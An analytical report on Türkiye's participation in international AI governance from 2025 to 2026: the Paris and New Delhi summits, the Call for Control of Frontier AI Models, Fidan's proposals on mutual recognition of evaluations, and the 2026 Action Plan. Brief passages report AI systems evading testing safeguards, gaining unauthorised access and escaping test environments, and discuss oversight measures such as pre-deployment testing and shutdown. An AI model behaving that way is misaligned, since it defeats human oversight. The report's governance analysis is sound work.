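France and India co-chaired the third summit. Its text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs in emphasis from the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Its priorities include wider access to AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good jobs and environmental sustainability. It launched a public-interest AI platform with nine founding countries and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

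Little of the statement concerns risk. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments that companies made there. Signatories promise to keep addressing one specific danger, the risk to the integrity of information. The statement does not mention biological weapons or systems that escape human control. A footnote limits it to civilian uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

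Türkiye is not on the list of signatories that the French presidency published on 11 February 2025. The list has 57 countries, counting Estonia, which appears twice, only once. It also includes international organisations, research institutes, campaign groups and a company, Hugging Face. The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe signed. Türkiye belongs to all three, but their signatures do not commit their members. The European Commission's entry is marked as including the 27 EU states, but the other organisations' entries have no such note.

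It is harder to rule out that Türkiye signed later. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs, slightly more than the first list contains. The gap could come from late signatures or from a different way of counting.

The list also does not show whether Türkiye attended, since participants came from more than 100 countries and many of those countries did not sign. It is unclear whether a Turkish official was in Paris.

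The United States and the United Kingdom attended but refused to sign the statement, and their refusal dominated the coverage. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. US Vice President JD Vance used his visit to warn against excessive regulation. Türkiye does not appear to have explained its own position, and the Turkish press may not have asked. *Rifts over artificial intelligence governance intensify polarization* (Sırt, 2025), a commentary in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, discussed the British and American refusals at length and described growing pressure on countries to choose sides, but did not mention that Türkiye was also missing from the signatories.

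Türkiye's ambassador in London, Ertaş, spoke about the summit to a business audience a week later. *Opening Remarks by Ambassador Ertaş at The Power of AI* describes a divide between a Europe that wanted more regulation and a United States focused on innovation, and reports that 58 participants had signed while the Americans and British had chosen not to. Ertaş did not place Türkiye on either side in that passage. He said only that Türkiye and the UK were both aware of a "historic turning point" and were looking for ways to work together.

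Disagreement with the statement's content would be a surprising explanation. Türkiye had taken part in the UNESCO Recommendation, the work of the OECD and the Council of Europe, and the Hiroshima AI Process, and the statement refers approvingly to all of them.

The parliamentary hearing of 4 February 2025, six days before the summit opened, is a better guide to official thinking at the time. According to the TBMM transcript, Yusuf Tancan of the DTO illustrated the risks of AI by showing MPs a video of an Uber self-driving car hitting a cyclist. He also talked about biased hiring and a young Belgian who killed himself after talking to a chatbot about climate change. He blamed such failures on inadequate models, flawed or biased data, and attackers who deliberately corrupt the data. Earlier in the hearing, he had mentioned mass manipulation and autonomous weapons.

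These risks are real, but they differ from those Türkiye had recognised in Seoul the previous May. In his remarks on risk, Tancan did not mention biological weapons or models that evade oversight. He told the MPs that AI is essentially a statistical model without feelings, consciousness or a will of its own. He was giving an introductory talk and may have kept to familiar examples. Even so, the DTO had evidently not begun using the Seoul language to explain AI to parliament.

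### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit was the first in the Global South. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people hoped the summit would give middle powers a way to shape AI, so that a few American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the benefits. Türkiye makes much the same case in asking for all nations to have a meaningful part in AI governance.

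The New Delhi declaration moved further from the concerns of Bletchley. The full text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is built around seven "chakras", or pillars, which include skills, energy efficiency, science and access to computing resources. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. The section on secure and trusted AI says that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and recognises voluntary measures led by industry. Most of the rest takes note of voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy. One of these projects, a network of institutions that use AI for science, has a similar name to the safety institutes' network but is separate from it.

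Türkiye is not on the New Delhi list of endorsers. Later additions to this list are easier to trace than those to the Paris list. The declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. The total was still 91 in the second half of March, when the Indian government magazine New India Samachar published *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Two of the 91 are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

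Türkiye's absence from the New Delhi list stands out more than its absence in Paris did, because almost everyone else signed. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed in Paris, did so in New Delhi, as did China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. Nigeria had signed in Paris, so Türkiye is the only Bletchley country absent from both the New Delhi list and the first Paris list.

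Neither Türkiye nor India seems to have given a reason, and it is unclear whether Türkiye sent a delegation. Türkiye probably loses little in practice. The declaration is not binding, and one of its more useful products, a shared collection of tools and tests for trustworthy AI, is meant to be open to all countries, whether or not they endorsed the text.

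## The 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, seven months after the New Delhi summit, Türkiye became one of the first 20 countries to sign "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also signed. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb started the initiative to keep the most advanced AI models under human control, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They released the Call during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, two days before the Security Council met to discuss AI.

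Like the summit declarations, the Call has no legal force. It still goes further than any summit text Türkiye endorsed, because it asks for mandatory testing and raises the possibility of a new international institution.

### The three demands

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published in full by the President of the Republic of Finland, begins with events that its signatories say have already happened, in which capable AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In Seoul in 2024, ministers had treated a model that evades human oversight as a future possibility.

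The signatories first want companies to develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. An evaluator with access only to the public version of a model may not be able to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that its safeguards hide.

The meaning of "mandatory" is less clear. A company can make testing compulsory under its own protocol, but only a government can impose a legal duty, and the signatories do not promise to legislate. The demand also concerns testing before deployment, so it may not cover a model that a company uses internally for months before release.

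The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This is probably the most useful part of the call for Türkiye. Without shared incident reports, the Turkish government might learn from the news that a model had broken out of a test environment in California, even if Turkish banks and ministries were using the same model.

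Finally, the Call asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable checks on whether companies and states keep their promises, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The Call does not define these thresholds, and neither had the Paris summit. Because the Call asks states only to explore an institution, a government can support this demand without agreeing to found one or accepting any particular design.

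### Who signed and who did not

Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan signed for Türkiye. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were the only other countries whose foreign ministers signed, and the Emirati minister is also deputy prime minister. The other 17 countries signed through a head of state or government, and Finland through both. The difference has no legal effect, but it is a little surprising that President Erdoğan did not sign, because he had personally presented the new national AI plan three months earlier. The government does not seem to have explained why. Fidan is still a more senior representative than the deputy minister who went to Bletchley.

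*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch. This was a serious weakness because the companies that build the most capable models are mostly American and Chinese, so the signatories were asking for tests on models developed largely outside their jurisdiction. They do have some leverage, since a government can set conditions for selling a model in its own market, and the EU's market is large enough for companies to care. Türkiye could do the same on a smaller scale, but it has no law requiring such tests.

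Support for the call grew after its launch, reaching 30 countries and the European Commission by 22 October, according to Anadolu Ajansı, which cited foreign ministry sources. The agency presented Türkiye's participation as reflecting its principled position that AI should be human-centred, safe, trustworthy and inclusive, and that countries should cooperate through the UN and leave none behind. It also stressed that Türkiye had joined on the first day and helped to connect regions. The emphasis on the date suggests that the government was not concerned only with the risks of AI.

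### The leaders' meeting of 28 October

Støre and Stubb invited the signatories to an online leaders' discussion on 28 October, where Fidan again represented Türkiye. The discussion covered the safety and oversight of frontier models, common standards, sharing information about risks, and cooperation with the UN.

Fidan called for joint capacity to test and evaluate frontier models and to share serious incidents. He proposed opening the institutes' network to all willing countries and writing voluntary guidelines to build confidence in critical areas. He also argued for an approach that every country could accept, in which governments recognise each other's safety evaluations under common rules. He said global trust in AI would depend on all countries having access to scientific capacity and the means to evaluate models. The public account of the meeting comes from the Turkish foreign ministry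 and does not record how the other governments responded.

Fidan emphasized voluntary guidelines, which are milder than the mandatory testing the Call demands. He may have wanted something that the United States and China could accept, or that governments could agree on quickly. Guidelines can come first and binding rules later, but he does not seem to have proposed a second stage.

Opening the network would help only countries that can contribute to its work, since a new member without a testing team could read the others' findings but add little. Türkiye does not appear to have a government institute that evaluates frontier models. The obvious candidate for this role is the AI institute of TÜBİTAK, the national research council, but its main job is to connect researchers with industry.

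Türkiye may already have some link to the network. In August, Anadolu Ajansı wrote that Türkiye would continue contributing to the agenda of several forums, including a "Global AI Safety Network". That is not the network's official name, and the agency did not describe any contribution.

### How mutual recognition would work

In trade, mutual recognition means that two countries agree to accept each other's product tests, so an exporter does not have to pay for the same test twice. Fidan did not set out a procedure for AI, but one would probably have to work similarly.

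Governments would first agree on what to test, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and on how to test it. Each government would approve evaluators and convince the others that those evaluators were competent. Other governments would receive an approved evaluator's results and accept them instead of repeating the tests. They would also need a way to withdraw acceptance, for instance if the developer changed the model or a serious incident cast doubt on the tests.

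Recognition of other countries' evaluations would appeal to a country without a frontier developer, such as Türkiye. Testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and privileged access, and an American company has little reason to give that access to every government that asks. Türkiye could instead rely on British results, for example, when deciding whether a model was safe enough for its hospitals. If recognition were mutual, foreign governments would also accept Turkish evaluations, and Turkish companies could have their models tested at home before selling them abroad.

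Under the scheme, a developer could take its model to the most lenient evaluator, so every member would depend on that evaluator's standards. Test results are also harder to transfer between countries for AI than for a product such as a kettle, because a model may behave differently in Turkish, with other software attached, or after an update. Türkiye would therefore still need some testers of its own to check how models behave locally and to judge the quality of foreign reports.

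### The UN panel and the Paris declaration

Türkiye's preference for the UN makes sense for a country outside the small groups that have led work on AI safety. Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, whereas the international network of AI safety institutes began with ten members.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly elected the Turkish physicist Melahat Bilge Demirköz to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the technology's risks and potential and how governments might manage it. In *Regarding the Election of Prof. Dr. Melahat Bilge Demirköz* (2026), Türkiye's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls her election "a concrete demonstration" of the importance Türkiye attaches to multilateral work on AI. But the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so Demirköz does not speak for the government, and her election gives Türkiye no say over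 the panel's conclusions.

Governments meet in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created together with the panel. Turkish officials often name the UN as the right place for such discussions, but it is unclear who has represented Türkiye in the Dialogue or what position the country has taken there.

Türkiye did not sign the next major text on frontier AI, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta.

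The Paris text is more detailed than the Call. Its signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment covers the period before release, which the Call leaves unclear. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

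The promises may prove weak in practice. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. Still, companies and governments signed the same document, which is an advance on the Call, which no company signed.

Türkiye's absence from Paris does not necessarily mean that it objected. Only five of the first 20 signatories of the Call signed in Paris, and Germany, Australia and Singapore are also missing. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Call for Control as part of the groundwork, so the two initiatives are not rivals. It is unclear whether France invited Türkiye.

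The Paris signatories adopted something close to what Fidan had asked for twelve days earlier. They recognised the role of the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in making evaluation results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also plan a public repository, which could include testing protocols and stress-test results. Türkiye, which did not sign, could still use the repository but will have less influence over its contents.

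### The Action Plan's targets for 2027

Türkiye sets out its own plans for AI diplomacy in the Action Plan 2026–2030. Erdoğan presented the plan in Istanbul in late June 2026, and it took effect on 18 August through Presidential Circular No. 2026/9, according to the law firm Moroğlu Arseven's *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*. In the foreword to *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*, Industry Minister Mehmet Fatih Kacır writes that the Ministry of Industry and Technology prepared the plan after holding workshops with nearly 500 professionals and receiving more than 2,200 usable proposals from a public survey.

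The diplomatic part of the plan is unusually specific. Anadolu Ajansı lists these minimum targets for the end of 2027:

| Area | Minimum target |
|---|---|
| Bilateral cooperation | Framework agreements with 5 countries |
| International bodies | Agreements with 3 institutions |
| Exports | Mutual recognition or cooperation on conformity checks in 3 target markets |
| Regional capacity | Programmes with 3 regional partners |
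| Turkic, Islamic or D-8 cooperation | 1 programme reaching 500 officials, researchers or entrepreneurs |
| Computing | Shared computing or data centre agreements with 2 strategic partners |
| Data | Joint data catalogues or model adaptation programmes in 2 sectors |

The regional partners belong to three organisations: the Organization of Turkic States, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, and the D-8, a group of developing countries with large Muslim populations. Türkiye wants to work with at least two Turkic states to develop a shared language model covering the Oghuz, Kipchak and Karluk branches of the Turkic languages, and to have a first version in use by the end of 2027. D-8 countries would run pilot projects in agriculture, energy, trade and industry. The programme with the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation is the most closely related to governance, and covers trustworthy and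 ethical AI, public services and digital literacy.

Officials intend to start with a few countries and narrow projects before attempting anything larger. They say each partnership is supposed to produce something usable beyond a signed agreement, such as a technical working group, a joint test protocol, a recognition mechanism or an arrangement that makes exporting easier. Yearly progress reports are to track the results.

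This is a sensible rule, but the government's record gives some reason for doubt. Turkish Minute's *Erdoğan sets new AI goals as previous strategy commitments remain unfulfilled* notes that the 2021–2025 strategy expired without Erdoğan giving a final account of whether its main targets had been met. Turkish Minute is critical of the government, but officials also gave differing completion figures for the old strategy, which is another reason for doubt. The new targets at least have numbers and a date, so they will be easier to check.

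### Safety, exports and standing

Fidan's October speech and the Action Plan both use the phrase "mutual recognition", but for different things. Fidan meant recognition of safety evaluations of frontier models. The plan covers Turkish AI products and industry-specific models, and aims to get them into foreign markets. An agreement of the kind the plan describes would not necessarily show whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack. The two kinds of recognition could still support each other, since both need trusted evaluators and common test methods.

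The evidence for a commercial motive is strong because the government states it openly. Anadolu Ajansı lists three aims for the plan's diplomacy: an active role in setting global standards, easier exports of Turkish products and models, and stronger regional leadership. The English summary in Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye targets 5 global AI deals by 2027* also puts standards and exports first. Even the plan's "Govern" pillar is largely about investment. Invest in Türkiye's *Türkiye Unveils AI Action Plan at Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026) lists under it at least $10 billion of mostly private investment in AI infrastructure and a promise to give foreign investors a roadmap within 30 business days. The commitment to help shape human-centred standards at the OECD, the G20 and the UN comes last.

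Türkiye's relations with the EU give it another commercial reason to care about standards. According to the EU's Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), their digital cooperation increasingly rests on practical integration in trade, standards and e-governance, while broader political alignment remains incomplete. Kacır told the TRT World Forum on 7 November that European programmes had given Turkish researchers and start-ups free access to computing worth $100 million, DHA reports.

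Kacır's speech also shows how the industry ministry combines regulation with growth. He called clear rules, effective oversight and the protection of fundamental rights a core responsibility of governments, but said that protecting society and encouraging innovation had to go together. He favoured a "human-centred, risk-based" approach, which generally means stricter rules for more dangerous uses. His figures were about capacity: 82,000 university students trained in AI skills and 9,000 researchers who had used the national supercomputing infrastructure.

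Regional and international standing is also a motive, though it is harder to separate from the others. According to Duyar, Erdoğan's circular justifies the plan partly by technological sovereignty and competitiveness, and lists trustworthy AI alongside them. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's AI strategy and the coming technological order* describes the plan as a "positional declaration" in an international competition, more than as industrial policy. That is one commentator's view in a pro-government newspaper, but it fits the stated aim of regional leadership and the foreign ministry's emphasis on Türkiye as a bridge.

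The main evidence for a safety motive is which texts Türkiye has signed. The summit texts it endorsed, at Bletchley and Seoul, address severe risks from frontier models, as the Call does. The Paris and New Delhi summit texts, which it does not appear to have signed, cover these risks only briefly. If Türkiye had wanted only visibility, it could easily have signed at New Delhi. But the Paris declaration of November 2026, the most detailed of all the texts on safety, does not fit this pattern.

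As at Bletchley, signing required very little of Türkiye. How the government uses its own money and staff is a better test of its priorities, and the plan suggests these resources will go towards exports and influence. None of the numerical targets in Anadolu Ajansı's account is for evaluating frontier models or reporting incidents, the two tasks Fidan stressed in October. Funding an evaluation institute would be much stronger evidence of concern about safety.

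According to Halavart's *Bakan Fidan'dan yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), Fidan told the Doha Forum in Qatar on 6 December 2026 that AI was no longer just a matter of technology for Türkiye but one of national security and survival. In Turkish politics, the word for survival, *beka*, usually means the survival of the state. Fidan therefore seems to have been less worried about AI escaping human control everywhere than about Türkiye being left behind. He said the country needed strategies that would give it a say in the new world order.

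He also admitted that regional crises had left too little attention for developments in AI. This may help explain Türkiye's uneven participation, although the industry ministry could have handled some of the work while the foreign ministry was occupied. TGRT Haber's *Bakan Fidan yapay zekada üzerinde durulmayan konuya işaret etti* (2026) reports that Fidan still spoke of such crises in Doha, citing apparently deadlocked talks between the United States and Iran, the war in Ukraine and a possible crisis in Syria caused by Israeli actions. According to Kaya's *Dışişleri Bakanı Hakan Fidan'dan Doha'da tarihi uyarılar!* (2026), he thought the most critical problem of the day was that the US–Iran war might resume and spread.
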